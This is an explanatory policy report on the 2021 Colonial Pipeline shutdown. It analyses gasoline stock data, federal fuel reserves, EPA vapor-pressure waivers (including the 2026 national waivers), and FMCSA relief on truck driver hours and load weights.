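By 21 May, East Coast stocks had regained only about 340,000 barrels and were 11.2 percent below their five-year average, the widest gap since January 2013, according to S&P Global. Gulf Coast stocks fell by 2.26 million barrels that week as the pipeline carried away the fuel that had built up there.

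Private companies produced information faster. On the Monday of the outage, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie flew a helicopter over the storage tanks in New York Harbor. It estimated that gasoline stocks there had fallen by only 0.1 percent since the previous Thursday, to about 16 million barrels, and that diesel and fuel oil stocks had fallen by 6 percent. This was useful evidence that supplies at the far end of the pipeline were holding up, and it came more than a week before EIA published any figures showing the outage's effects.

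EIA's weekly stock figures also leave out filling stations, and a busy station can sell out in hours. Reporters turned to people such as Patrick DeHaan, an analyst at GasBuddy, whose app lets drivers report prices and empty pumps. Good Morning America (2021) carried his advice against panic buying. State-by-state counts circulated widely, and McGraw Hill's *Gasoline Pipeline Hack Causes Fuel Shortage on East Coast* (2021), written for students, reported that 12 percent of North Carolina's stations were out of gasoline at one point. Officials were in regular contact with retailers, so they too had faster reports than EIA's. Such reports are uneven because they depend on who sends them in.

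### Why 16 days of supply did not last 16 days

Analysts often express stocks as days of supply, which means dividing the fuel in a region by the amount it uses each day. In March 2021 suppliers sold 63.96 million gallons of gasoline a day in the Lower Atlantic states. At 42 gallons to the barrel, that is about 1.52 million barrels a day. The region held 24.6 million barrels on 7 May, so:

24.6 million barrels ÷ 1.52 million barrels a day ≈ 16 days

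The IEA's figure for the whole East Coast at the end of April was about 20 days. Yet many stations in the Southeast ran out within five days of the shutdown, mainly because much of the fuel counted in these totals was not available to drivers there.

Some of the gasoline counted in federal stock figures was not available for delivery. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) counts gasoline at refineries and large terminals, in transit to them, and inside pipelines, according to its *Weekly Stocks*. When a pipeline stops, most of the fuel inside it is stuck there. Terminals also cannot use all the fuel in their tanks, because the pumps need a minimum level to work.

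The figure is also a regional total, so it doesn't show local shortages. Florida accounts for a third of the Lower Atlantic's gasoline sales, but gasoline stored in Tampa is little use to a driver in Charlotte without a ship or enough trucks to move it. A terminal can also have plenty of premium and no regular.

The calculation also assumes that people buy gasoline at the usual rate. If they buy 50 percent more, a 16-day supply lasts less than 11 days. Analysts at S&P Global estimated that drivers hoarded roughly 5 million barrels in the week of the outage, equal to more than three days of normal sales in the Lower Atlantic.

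The official demand figures probably missed about half of the extra fuel drivers bought. EIA measured national demand that week at 9.22 million barrels a day, while S&P Global put underlying demand at 8.86 million, a difference of only about 2.5 million barrels over seven days. The rest probably came from stations' own tanks, which EIA's figures would miss because they measure fuel leaving refineries, terminals and pipelines rather than sales at the pump.

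The 16-day figure is too low in one respect, because it leaves out new deliveries. Ships and the Products (SE) Pipeline were still bringing some fuel, and Colonial was delivering a little under manual control. Days of supply is useful for comparing regions or noticing that one has started the summer with low stocks, but in an outage officials need to know how long each terminal can last and when its next delivery will arrive. For much of the Southeast, the timing of the next delivery depended on when Colonial restarted.

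### The federal reserves

The federal government had three fuel stockpiles in 2021, and none was well suited to a gasoline shortage in the Southeast. The largest, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, holds crude oil on the Gulf Coast. Refineries there already had enough crude, and the IEA reported that several had cut production because they could not ship their fuel. More crude would only have added to the surplus. A second reserve held a million barrels of diesel for heating homes in the Northeast.

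DOE's third reserve, the Northeast Gasoline Supply Reserve, did hold gasoline. The department set it up after Superstorm Sandy damaged refineries and terminals around New York Harbor in 2012. It contained one million barrels, with 900,000 near New York Harbor and 100,000 in South Portland, Maine, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Northeast Gasoline Supply Reserve (NGSR)*. The full reserve would have met the Lower Atlantic's gasoline needs for about 16 hours.

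It was also at the northern end of the pipeline, so gasoline from New York would have had to travel south by ship or truck, which were scarce and needed for other supplies. Releasing it locally would have added to the 16 million barrels already in New York Harbor, where stocks had barely fallen.

A reserve in the Southeast would have been more useful. Georgia and North Carolina together use about 610,000 barrels of gasoline a day, so a million barrels stored near Atlanta and Charlotte could have supplied both states for a little over a day and a half. Trucks would still have had to deliver it, and lines at terminals were already part of the problem. DOE had kept the northeastern reserve small because it wanted to give companies a few days to recover from a disaster without encouraging them to hold less fuel of their own.

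In March 2024, Congress ordered DOE to sell the gasoline and close the reserve. *Biden releasing 1 million barrels of gasoline from Northeast reserve* (Daly) reported that DOE offered the gasoline in lots of 100,000 barrels. DOE awarded the contracts that July. The law also bars DOE from creating another regional fuel reserve unless the president requests the money in an annual budget and Congress approves it.

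## How EPA waived gasoline standards

With DOE's agreement, EPA issued three fuel waivers for the Colonial outage, two on 11 May and one on 28 May. The waivers made more gasoline legal to sell but did not provide a way to transport it to the places Colonial had stopped supplying. They also let companies extend their gasoline supplies by mixing in butane, a cheap, light fuel. Butane could have added about 60,000 barrels a day in the five states that had lost roughly 835,000 barrels a day.

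### Why gasoline differs by season and place

Gasoline gives off vapors that react in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. EPA therefore limits how easily summer gasoline can evaporate. It measures this by Reid vapor pressure (RVP), the pressure of a fuel's vapor at 100°F, in pounds per square inch (psi). Winter gasoline can have a higher RVP because ozone is less of a problem in the cold and engines start more easily on fuel that evaporates readily.

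Butane raises RVP sharply, so refiners leave some of it out in summer, which reduces the amount of gasoline they can sell. EPA's *National Fuel Waiver to Create Single National Gasoline Pool* (2026) gives this as a reason for suspending the summer limits during a later shortage.

Refineries, pipelines and terminals must switch to summer gasoline by 1 May, and filling stations by 1 June. The summer season ends on 15 September. Colonial shut down on 7 May, when terminals should have just finished clearing out their winter gasoline.

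The limits also vary by place. The basic federal limit for summer gasoline is 9.0 psi, or 10 psi for gasoline with the usual 10 percent ethanol, which makes it evaporate more easily. Some areas with poor air quality must use reformulated gasoline (RFG), which has a summer limit of 7.4 psi. Gasoline sold elsewhere is called conventional. Other places have had limits in between. In 2016, for example, 13 counties around Atlanta and five around Nashville had a federal limit of 7.8 psi, according to *Fuel Waivers*, EPA's running list of waivers. States can also require their own blends, known as boutique fuels.

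These differences matter mainly in an outage, when they can leave one area short of gasoline while its neighbour has fuel to spare. Reformulated gasoline (RFG) is required in Richmond and Norfolk, Virginia, but nowhere in North Carolina. In summer, a Richmond station that has run out cannot legally sell conventional gasoline trucked from a North Carolina terminal. Companies also have to store the two kinds separately, because a mixture would not qualify as RFG.

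Refiners usually ship an unfinished base gasoline, and terminals add the ethanol. Refiners make a different base for areas that use reformulated gasoline (RFG) than for other areas, so a terminal cannot turn one into the other just by changing how much ethanol it adds.

### What the law requires

Section 211(c)(4)(C) of the Clean Air Act lets EPA suspend fuel standards temporarily. Congress added this emergency power in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which became law on 8 August. EPA used it three weeks later, after Hurricane Katrina, waiving gasoline and diesel standards in four Gulf Coast states on 30 August and nationwide the next day.

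To grant a waiver, EPA's administrator must have the energy secretary's agreement and find that:

- extreme and unusual circumstances are preventing an adequate supply of fuel that meets the standards from reaching consumers;
- the cause is an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and not a lack of prudent planning by the area's fuel suppliers;
- the waiver is in the public interest;
- it covers the smallest area necessary to deal with the problem.

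A single waiver can last at most 20 days. It applies only to federal requirements, so a state with its own fuel rules has to decide separately whether to relax them.

Michael Regan, then the EPA administrator, made all four findings in EPA's *May 2021 Fuel Waiver Concerning the Colonial Pipeline Shutdown* (2021), a short letter to three governors and the mayor of Washington, DC. He wrote that EPA and DOE had been monitoring supplies, but he cited no figures for stocks, sales or stations without fuel. He also did not explain why the area he had chosen was the smallest necessary.

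Regan's most debatable finding was that the cyberattack could not reasonably have been foreseen and was not due to poor planning by the fuel suppliers. The attackers had got in through an old account that Colonial had never closed, and the pipeline safety regulator later alleged that the company had prepared badly for operating the pipeline manually. The finding may still have been correct, because the test is about the fuel's suppliers and Colonial carries fuel that belongs to other companies. Regan did not say whether he counted Colonial as a supplier.

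The test excludes the pipeline operator's conduct for a good reason. Refusing a waiver would have hurt drivers and fuel sellers for Colonial's mistakes. But this exclusion also means the waiver power gives pipeline companies no incentive to prepare better.

EPA had waived fuel standards because of Colonial disruptions before 2021. In June 2007, it relaxed the RVP limit in North Carolina for eleven days because of a leak on the pipeline (EPA, 2007). In September 2016, after the pipeline leaked in Alabama, EPA waived the 7.8 psi limit around Atlanta and Nashville, and two days later it waived RFG requirements in eleven states and Washington, DC.

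### The three waivers of May 2021

| | Morning of 11 May | Evening of 11 May | 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | RFG areas of Maryland, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Washington, DC | Alabama, Delaware, part of Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee, Virginia and Washington, DC | Same as the evening of 11 May |
| Fuel allowed | Summer conventional gasoline in RFG areas, up to 10 psi with ethanol | Summer or winter gasoline below 13.5 psi | Summer or winter gasoline up to 13.5 psi |
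| Mixing RFG and conventional gasoline | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| End date | 18 May | 31 May | 6 June |

Regan signed the first letter at 7:50 a.m. on 11 May, the fifth day of the outage. It let companies sell summer conventional gasoline in areas that normally require reformulated gasoline. EPA (2021) announced that the waiver would run through 18 May. After that, companies could no longer make or import conventional gasoline for those areas, but Fortune (2021) reported that they could sell what was already in the distribution system.

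The reformulated gasoline (RFG) waiver did almost nothing for the states with the worst shortages. Georgia, the Carolinas and Tennessee had no areas that required RFG. Their stations could already sell conventional gasoline but could not get enough of it.

That evening, EPA (2021) announced a much broader waiver covering twelve states and Washington, DC. It allowed both summer and winter gasoline below 13.5 psi and let companies mix RFG with conventional gasoline, according to S&P Global's *US EPA expands emergency fuel waiver to 12 states* (2021). This was the first federal relief from the summer limits for areas that did not use RFG. Colonial began its full restart less than a day later.

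EPA gave some thought to geography when it set the boundaries. The 28 May letter includes only 37 Florida counties, all in the northern half of the state, and leaves out Miami and Tampa, which get their fuel by sea. EPA's reason for including Louisiana and Mississippi is less clear, since gasoline stocks on the Gulf Coast were rising. In EPA's *May 28, 2021, Third Fuel Waiver Concerning Conventional and Reformulated Gasoline* (2021), Regan again found that the area was the smallest necessary but gave no reasons.

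By then, Colonial had been reporting normal volumes for eleven days. Regan still found that extreme and unusual circumstances would prevent an adequate supply of gasoline that met the standards. East Coast stocks, which were 11.2 percent below their five-year average on 21 May, gave some support for this finding, but he did not cite them.

EPA may have had a more practical reason for the extension. The previous waiver was due to end on 31 May, and filling stations had to meet the summer standards from 1 June. Without more time, a station that had legally bought winter gasoline during the shortage might have been unable to sell it from that day. The new waiver gave the industry another six days.

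EPA also set out how to return to the normal rules. From 7 June, companies could no longer put gasoline that didn't meet the summer standards into the terminal tanks that supply filling stations. Terminals and stations could sell what they already had until it ran out. This kept usable fuel from going unsold while supplies were still recovering, but it meant that some high-volatility gasoline could remain on sale after the waiver ended.

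### How much gasoline butane could add

According to the White House transcript, Regan told reporters on 12 May that the waiver would let companies blend butane into existing gasoline, increasing the supply "by up to 5 percent." A simple calculation shows the figure was plausible.

Suppose a terminal has 1,000 barrels of summer gasoline at 10 psi, and the waiver raises the limit to 13.5 psi. Butane has a vapor pressure of about 52 psi. If the pressure of the mixture is the average of its ingredients, weighted by volume, the terminal can add about 91 barrels:

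(1,000 × 10 + 91 × 52) ÷ 1,091 ≈ 13.5 psi

The added butane would increase the supply by about 71 barrels, or 7 percent, according to a common refinery formula that raises each pressure to the power of 1.25 before averaging. A simple average gives about 9 percent, which is too high because butane raises the pressure of a blend by more than its share of the volume.

Regan's 5 percent would bring the gasoline to between 12 and 12.5 psi, comfortably within the limit. He did not explain how EPA had reached the figure. Terminals could be expected to blend in less butane than the legal maximum, because they need a supply of it and the equipment to blend it safely, and because very volatile gasoline can make engines run badly in hot weather.

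At first, suppliers in the RFG areas also could not use butane to stretch their supply, because EPA's morning waiver of 11 May expressly kept the ban on blending it into summer RFG. Under that waiver, a Baltimore terminal could sell conventional gasoline but could not add butane to its RFG.

A 5 percent gain would have been modest for the five states most dependent on Colonial. They normally used about 1.19 million barrels of gasoline a day, so butane could have added at most about 60,000 barrels a day, or 7 percent of what they had lost. Adding that much would have required every terminal to have gasoline to blend with the butane.

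### Why the waivers could not replace deliveries

Apart from butane, the waivers relied on existing gasoline. They allowed sales of leftover winter gasoline, but most terminals had probably sold theirs before 1 May. They also allowed companies to sell conventional gasoline in areas that required reformulated gasoline, which helped only where a supply was close enough to deliver. EPA Administrator Michael Regan acknowledged on 12 May that the waiver alone would not solve the supply problem.

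The main surplus was on the Gulf Coast. Refineries there had already switched to summer production, so much of this gasoline was probably legal to sell in Georgia or North Carolina without a waiver, but suppliers needed a way to transport it there.

The length of a waiver matters for imports. A cargo from Europe takes at least ten days to arrive, so one ordered on 11 May could not have reached the East Coast before 21 May. The morning waiver ended on 18 May, too early to cover that cargo. The evening waiver left enough time, although an importer still risked the pipeline restarting and prices falling before the ship arrived.

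A waiver is a sensible measure when a pipeline stops. It costs the government little, can take effect immediately, and lifts a rule that might otherwise keep a scarce delivery from being sold. If the only truck available in Norfolk is carrying conventional gasoline, drivers are better off if the station can sell it. The more deliveries like this the waivers made possible, the more they eased the shortages.

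### The ethanol industry's request

On 11 May, two ethanol trade groups asked EPA to go further by making it easier to sell E15, gasoline with up to 15 percent ethanol. Geoff Cooper, head of the Renewable Fuels Association, wanted EPA to suspend rules on fuel surveys and on how stations sell E15, and to adopt proposed changes to its rules on underground storage tanks (Krueger 2021, *E15 can help alleviate fuel shortages from pipeline shutdown*). Cooper argued that this would let many stations start selling E15 at once. He said the industry could quickly bring into use at least 180,000 barrels a day of idle production capacity.

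Growth Energy, the other group, asked EPA to make E15 available at every fuel terminal in the affected areas. Its chief executive, Emily Skor, also wanted the agency to drop restrictions on selling E15 and ordinary gasoline through the same hose. Those restrictions are meant to keep E15 out of vehicles not approved for it. EPA allows it only in cars and light trucks from model year 2001 or later.

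More ethanol would have stretched the available gasoline a little. Ninety barrels of base gasoline make 100 barrels of the usual blend or about 106 barrels of E15. Switching every station in the five states to E15 would have added roughly 70,000 barrels a day, slightly more than butane could have. The benefit to drivers would have been smaller, because ethanol contains about a third less energy per gallon than gasoline.

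This is also much less than the 180,000 barrels a day that Cooper offered, because ethanol must be mixed with gasoline. Not every station could have switched within days, either. Even in 2026, only a little over 3,000 stations nationwide sold E15, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA's Lee Zeldin announces fuel waiver at CERAWeek*.

The proposal's one real advantage was that ethanol did not depend on Colonial, because it normally reaches terminals by rail, truck or barge. But some of the changes the groups wanted, such as those to the storage tank rules, would have outlasted the emergency. The waiver of 28 May did not mention E15.

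### The cost in air quality

Gasoline that evaporates more readily adds to smog, so with each waiver EPA accepted some loss of air quality to increase the fuel supply. The tradeoff was greatest in the RFG areas, which had the strictest limits because their air was worst. The legal limit on vapor pressure in those areas rose from 7.4 psi to 10 psi on the morning of 11 May and to 13.5 psi that evening.

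Regan answered that the waivers were limited in area and duration. "At this time, we do not anticipate air quality problems," he told reporters. He gave no estimate of the extra emissions, but there were reasons to think they would be small. The 13.5 psi limit was a maximum, and most of the gasoline in the system already met the summer standards. The waivers also ended in early June, before the hottest part of the summer.

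This answer depends on the waivers staying short. Ozone tends to build up on hot, still days, so a few weeks of more volatile gasoline may do little harm in May but could do much more in July. EPA has since suspended summer standards for much longer.

### The national waivers of 2026

After the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the conflict disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and gasoline prices rose. Fischler reports in *Trump EPA to ease restrictions on summer ethanol-blend sales* that seven Midwestern governors asked EPA on 6 March to allow summer sales of E15. On 25 March, the new administrator, Lee Zeldin, issued a nationwide waiver.

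EPA allowed gasoline with 9 to 15 percent ethanol to be sold everywhere under a single vapor pressure limit of 10 psi from 1 May. It immediately suspended federal enforcement of state boutique fuel rules. EPA wanted companies to be able to send the same gasoline to almost any state.

The new limit mattered most for E15 and in areas with stricter limits. It made no difference to ordinary 10 percent blends where 10 psi was already allowed. In an RFG area, raising the limit from 7.4 to 10 psi allows roughly 5 or 6 percent more butane, by the two methods used above. EPA also lifted the ban on blending butane into summer RFG, a ban it had kept in the first Colonial waiver, but required blenders to monitor the mixture continuously and check their equipment every week.

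#### How 20 days became a whole summer

EPA issued the waiver 37 days before the new limit took effect, to give companies time to prepare. EPA lists eight renewals of some or all of the national relief, the first on 13 April and the last on 20 August. In May, Zeldin wrote that the agency intended to keep issuing new waivers as long as the extreme and unusual circumstances lasted.

The last national renewal kept the 10 psi limit through 31 August, then suspended all federal summer limits from 1 September so that companies could start selling winter gasoline early. AgWired's *EPA Extends Waiver for E15 Through September 15* (2026) reported that the renewal would last until the end of the summer season. The national waivers therefore covered all 138 days from 1 May to 15 September.

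EPA approved year-round sales of E15 in 2019, but a federal appeals court struck down that rule in July 2021. Each summer from 2022 to 2025, the agency issued seven consecutive emergency waivers to keep E15 on sale from 1 May to 15 September. The 2026 waivers also relaxed the limits for other gasoline.

In practice, the 20-day limit is a deadline for reviewing a waiver. Regan told reporters in May 2021 that EPA could issue a new waiver after the first 20 days, and the three Colonial waivers together lasted 27 days. For each renewal, the administrator must make the legal findings again and the energy secretary must agree. The limit makes a waiver easier to end, since EPA only has to let it expire, but the agency can still renew one all summer.

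Frequent renewals also make it harder for refiners to plan. Gasoline takes about two weeks to travel from Houston to New York on Colonial's pipeline, so a refiner needs to know what will be legal when the fuel arrives. Zeldin's promise to keep renewing the waivers made planning easier, but it also made each 20-day review look more like a formality.

#### How far the legal test can stretch

Zeldin found that the smallest area the waiver needed to cover was the entire country. The finding had some basis, since oil prices and supplies are linked across the country, and EPA had also issued nationwide waivers in 2005 and 2020. But the 2026 shortages were more serious in some places than in others. In his letter of 19 May, Zeldin discussed the West Coast's particular dependence on Asian refineries but applied the same waiver to every state.

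EPA's 2026 finding of inadequate supply was also looser than its 2021 finding. National gasoline stocks were 5 percent below their five-year average in May 2026, while stocks in the Lower Atlantic states were 7 percent below average on the morning Colonial shut down, before the outage had affected anyone. Zeldin also cited the loss of oil shipments and the lack of spare refining capacity, and wrote that EPA was using its discretion to decide what counted as an adequate supply.

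Some of these causes were gradual. US refining capacity had been falling for years and was 490,000 barrels a day lower in December 2025 than in January 2020. Fuel suppliers could have planned for that decline, even if they could not have foreseen the war. By May, EPA expected most oil production and trade not to return to normal until late 2026 or early 2027. The legal test is whether the original event was unforeseeable, so EPA can keep renewing a waiver long after everyone knows the disruption will continue.

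The administration also presented the waivers as a way to lower prices, although the legal test is about supply. The American Farm Bureau Federation, which represents farmers, expected savings of as much as 30 cents a gallon, while gasoline analysts expected less than 10, Gustin reported in *As prices soar, EPA greenlights higher ethanol blends in gasoline*.

EPA said in March 2026 that its waiver would not change existing environmental protections, which is hard to accept because the suspended standards exist to reduce smog. In his May letter, Zeldin weighed the benefit of more gasoline but did not estimate the extra pollution. Regan's 2021 waivers were at least limited in area and time, while the 2026 waivers covered every state for the whole ozone season.

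The law still had a limited effect on the waivers. When the federal summer season ended, EPA narrowed the gasoline waivers to Arizona, California and Texas, where state RVP limits ran later into the year. EPA dropped Texas on 1 October and California at the end of that month. It also issued separate diesel waivers for Texas and for Alaska north of the Arctic Circle. On 10 November, EPA extended both diesel waivers through 3 December and renewed Arizona's gasoline waiver for another 20 days, more than seven months after it first suspended federal enforcement of state fuel rules.

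## Relaxed limits on truck drivers and loads

EPA's waivers let companies sell more kinds of gasoline, but trucks still had to deliver it. The Department of Transportation relaxed the limits on how long fuel-truck drivers could work and helped states allow heavier loads. On short trips, the longer hours could let a driver deliver one more load a day. Replacing the whole pipeline would have taken about 12,000 truckloads a day, and the industry was already short of qualified drivers.

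### The normal limits

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the part of the department that regulates trucking, sets the hours-of-service rules. FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* gives the main limits for drivers who carry goods:

- After 10 consecutive hours off duty, a driver may drive for at most 11 hours.
- All of that driving must fall within 14 hours of coming on duty, and taking a break does not extend the 14 hours.
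- A driver who has driven for 8 hours must stop driving for at least 30 minutes, though time spent loading or unloading counts as a stop.
- A driver may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 hours in eight. Taking 34 consecutive hours off restarts the count.

The rules are meant to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. They limit drivers' time at work and leave time for sleep, according to the National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations*.

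Many fuel deliveries are local. Drivers who stay within 150 air miles of their base (about 173 ordinary miles) and return within 14 hours do not have to keep the usual duty logs, but the driving limits still apply to them. FMCSA had expanded this exception a year before the outage, in *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020).

### What FMCSA suspended on 9 May

FMCSA's emergency power comes from section 390.23 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In 2021 this section lifted the truck safety rules in Parts 390 to 399 for drivers and companies providing emergency relief. The president, a governor or FMCSA could trigger this relief for up to 30 days by declaring a regional emergency, according to the older wording in PocketLaw's *§ 390.23 Relief from regulations*.

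FMCSA used this power on the afternoon of Sunday 9 May, two days after the shutdown. Its *Regional Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23* (2021) covered 17 states, from Texas to New York, and Washington, DC. It applied to companies and drivers carrying gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and other refined products into those areas to relieve shortages caused by the shutdown. Three days later, *Questions and Answers on Colonial Pipeline Emergency* (2021), by FMCSA and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), confirmed that ethanol was also covered.

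Although the administration called this an hours-of-service waiver, FMCSA had also suspended rules in Parts 390 to 399 that set qualifications for drivers, require vehicle inspections and forbid people to drive when they are too ill or tired to do so safely. In its general guidance, *Part 390 § 390.23 Relief from regulations FAQ001* (2020), FMCSA still expected drivers to use good judgement and not to drive while fatigued, but this is harder for an inspector to enforce than a rule.

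Companies still had to test drivers for drugs and alcohol, and drivers still needed a commercial licence. The rules on insurance, hazardous materials, and truck size and weight also stayed in force. Drivers and companies that FMCSA had ordered off the road could not use the relief until the agency lifted the order.

The relief ended when a driver took on other cargo or the company sent the driver elsewhere to start normal work, although the driver could first return to base with an empty truck. A driver who had worked 14 hours on emergency deliveries needed a 10-hour break before starting normal work. One who had worked nine hours could do up to five hours of normal work before the break. However, FMCSA set no daily maximum for drivers who kept delivering emergency fuel.

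### Why the relief lasted into June

FMCSA added West Virginia on 11 May in its *Amended Regional Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23* (2021). It added Connecticut in a second amendment the next day, bringing the total to 19 states and Washington, DC. The relief was due to end on 8 June, after the maximum 30 days.

On 4 June, FMCSA extended the waiver to 18 June for Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Kentucky, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee and Texas. Colonial had been reporting normal volumes for 18 days when FMCSA granted the extension.

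On 12 May, Buttigieg justified acting before the restart by telling reporters at the White House that a pipeline takes time to return to full service after the company announces a restart, and that shortages could continue in the meantime. This was also a good reason to keep the relief through the second half of May, while terminals and stations were still restocking.

The case for relief in June was weaker. In its *Extension and Modification of the Amended Regional Emergency Declaration* (2021), FMCSA said only that emergency conditions "have not abated" and gave no figures. Its choice of states is also hard to explain by dependence on Colonial. Virginia lost the relief although it relied heavily on the pipeline, while Texas, where the pipeline begins, kept it. Administrative boundaries may partly explain the choice, because FMCSA's eastern office signed the May declaration but not the extension.

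The extension also added safety conditions. FMCSA restored the ban on driving while fatigued and required companies to give any driver who asked for immediate rest at least 10 hours off. Drivers had to record their hours in their usual way, and companies had to report serious crashes within 24 hours.

These conditions may not have come from a review of what happened in May. The extension cites the number of FMCSA's separate COVID-19 declaration and in one place refers to relief efforts "related to COVID-19." FMCSA had renewed that declaration nine days earlier, in its *Extension of the Expanded Modified Emergency Declaration No. 2020-002* (2021), and seems to have copied some of its text into the extension.

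### Permits for heavier loads

The 9 May declaration did not let trucks carry more fuel, because emergency declarations do not lift weight limits, as FMCSA's *Part 390 § 390.23 Relief from regulations FAQ004* (2020) explains. Federal law generally limits trucks on Interstate highways to 80,000 pounds, including the vehicle. States have more freedom to set weight limits on their own roads. By 11 May, North Carolina and Georgia had allowed heavier tank trucks, according to the White House.

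A gallon of gasoline weighs a little over 6 pounds, so a permit for an extra 5,000 pounds would let a truck carry about 800 more gallons, if its tank had room. That is roughly 9 percent more than a typical load of 8,500 gallons.

States could permit overweight trucks on their own roads, but they can permit overweight relief deliveries on Interstates only in the 120 days after the president declares a major disaster. President Biden had not declared the Colonial shutdown a major disaster, but on 11 May the U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT Announces Additional Measures to Help States* (2021) identified ten states that could use declarations already in force for other disasters: Alabama, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, New Jersey, North Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia.

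The exception for overweight trucks was a quick way to help, but a state's eligibility depended on its recent disasters rather than its need for fuel. South Carolina was not eligible, although it was one of the five states most dependent on Colonial, so an overweight tanker leaving Charlotte on Interstate 77 could not use the exception after crossing into South Carolina. States' authority under the exception also ended on different dates, from 4 June in Maryland to 7 September in Virginia.

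Each state still had to issue its own permits. States often limit these permits to particular routes so they can check whether the bridges can carry the extra weight. FMCSA and FHWA noted that some states also let fuel trucks bypass weigh and inspection stations. This saved time, but it removed a safety check while some trucks were heavier than usual and FMCSA had suspended the federal inspection rules.

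### How many trucks it would take

If a tanker holds 8,500 gallons, replacing Colonial's full capacity of 2.5 million barrels (105 million gallons) a day would take:

105,000,000 ÷ 8,500 ≈ 12,350 loads a day

Replacing the pipeline's full flow by truck would take one load every seven seconds, day and night. Replacing only the 835,000 barrels of gasoline a day that the five most dependent states had lost would take about 4,100 loads a day.

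To replace the pipeline, trucks would have to bring fuel from refineries or ports, which are much farther from most stations than the local terminal. Suppose a truck collects gasoline 400 miles from where it is needed, roughly the distance from the Mississippi coast to Atlanta. At an average of 50 miles an hour, the round trip takes 16 hours of driving, plus an hour to load and unload, which takes a driver two days under the normal limits. Delivering 4,100 loads a day this way would require about 8,200 trucks, each with its own driver.

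Without the limits, a driver could complete the trip in one 17-hour shift. This would be dangerous, and the driver would then need a long rest, so the number of trips would not double.

#### What extra hours add on a short trip

Longer hours for drivers are more useful when a local terminal has run out of fuel but another one not far away still has some. If the second terminal is 60 miles from the stations and the truck averages 40 miles an hour, the round trip takes three hours of driving. Loading and unloading take half an hour each, for a total of four hours.

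Under the normal limits, a driver can make three trips in 12 hours. A fourth would bring the total to 16 hours, 12 of them driving, and would break both daily limits. With those limits suspended, the driver could make the fourth trip and deliver another 8,500 gallons, or about 200 barrels.

Lines at the terminal change the result:

| Length of each round trip | Loads under the normal limits | Loads in a 16-hour day |
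|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3 | 4 |
| 5 hours, including an extra hour in line | 2 | 3 |

With an extra hour's wait for each load, the driver would need 15 hours to deliver the three loads that normally take 12. In this example, relaxing the limits only makes up for the delay.

Drivers also face a weekly limit. A driver who works five 12-hour days reaches 60 hours and must normally take 34 hours off, which rules out working a sixth day. That sixth day would add three loads without making any day longer.

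#### Why trucks and loading racks still matter

Trucks fill up at loading racks, and each lane of a rack can serve only one truck at a time. If loading takes half an hour, a lane can fill at most 48 trucks a day, so loading 4,100 trucks a day would keep about 86 lanes busy around the clock. When a rack is already full, letting drivers work more hours only lengthens the line. This was probably a constraint in Alabama, where trucks were already waiting in long lines on 11 May.

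Many tank trucks were idle that spring for lack of drivers, so the number of trucks mattered less. Nine days before the attack, Darnell (2021) reported in *Lack of tanker truck drivers could lead to gas shortages this summer* that the shortage had idled 20 to 25 percent of tank trucks, compared with 10 percent in 2019, according to the National Tank Truck Carriers, an industry group.

Evidence from after the outage also pointed to a shortage of drivers rather than trucks. Transport Topics' *Tank Truck Driver Scarcity Could Result in Spot Fuel Shortages* quoted the oil analyst Tom Kloza as saying that companies had enough trucks. Industry officials had told him they were short about 16 percent of the drivers they needed each day. To compensate, the remaining drivers would each have to do about 19 percent more work, which would turn a 12-hour day into a little over 14 hours, not counting any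 extra travel to more distant terminals.

FUELIowa's *New Survey Sheds Light on the Extent of the Driver Shortage* (2022) reports figures from the National Tank Truck Carriers for the two years from May 2019. Applications to drive petroleum trucks fell by 41.6 percent, the number of qualified drivers fell by 23.3 percent, and companies hauled 11 percent fewer loads. The group blamed the driver shortage for the fall in loads, but the pandemic had also reduced demand for fuel. If the figures are comparable, each remaining driver was hauling about 16 percent more loads than before, which would leave less spare time for an emergency.

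Suspending the limits on hours could not quickly bring in new drivers, because fuel-truck drivers still needed the right licence. That spring the National Tank Truck Carriers argued that an hours-of-service waiver was not the solution to the shortage, according to Bulk Transporter's *NTTC enters national spotlight amid summer gasoline shortage scare*. This is true of a shortage that lasts for years, but in an outage of less than a week, longer hours were one of the few ways to get more work from the existing drivers. Buttigieg said on 12 May that the department had received "indications and feedback" that the waiver was having an effect, but he gave no figures.

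### What came of the rail survey

Rail could have carried fuel with fewer truck drivers. When the Federal Railroad Administration surveyed rail companies, it also asked whether it could help them carry more fuel inland, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT Details Ongoing Efforts to Help Mitigate Potential Impacts* (2021).

The department does not appear to have published the results of the rail survey. On 12 May, Buttigieg reported that a similar survey of American ships was complete, but he did not mention the rail survey. In July, Deputy Secretary Trottenberg told senators how the department had responded but gave no figures for trucks or rail (*Pipeline Cybersecurity*, 2021).

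Rail would have been slow to organise. A tank car holds about 30,000 gallons, so replacing the five states' lost gasoline would have taken roughly twelve 100-car trains a day. AFPM, a trade group for refiners, said that fuel companies could switch to trucks, ships and rail, but that rerouting such large quantities took time. Colonial restarted a day after the department announced the survey, so companies had little reason to arrange rail shipments.

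### The unknown cost in safety

Tired drivers are more dangerous, so longer hours probably increased the risk of crashes, but nobody knows by how much. A crash involving a gasoline tanker can also cause a fire. The relief may still have been justified if it brought fuel to ambulances and other essential vehicles. FMCSA would have needed to know how many drivers worked past the normal limits and how often they crashed to weigh these effects.

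The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had promised to monitor drivers' hours during the outage. But for the first 26 days, its declaration suspended the federal rule requiring drivers to log their hours. The agency did not require 24-hour crash reports until 4 June, after the worst of the shortage.

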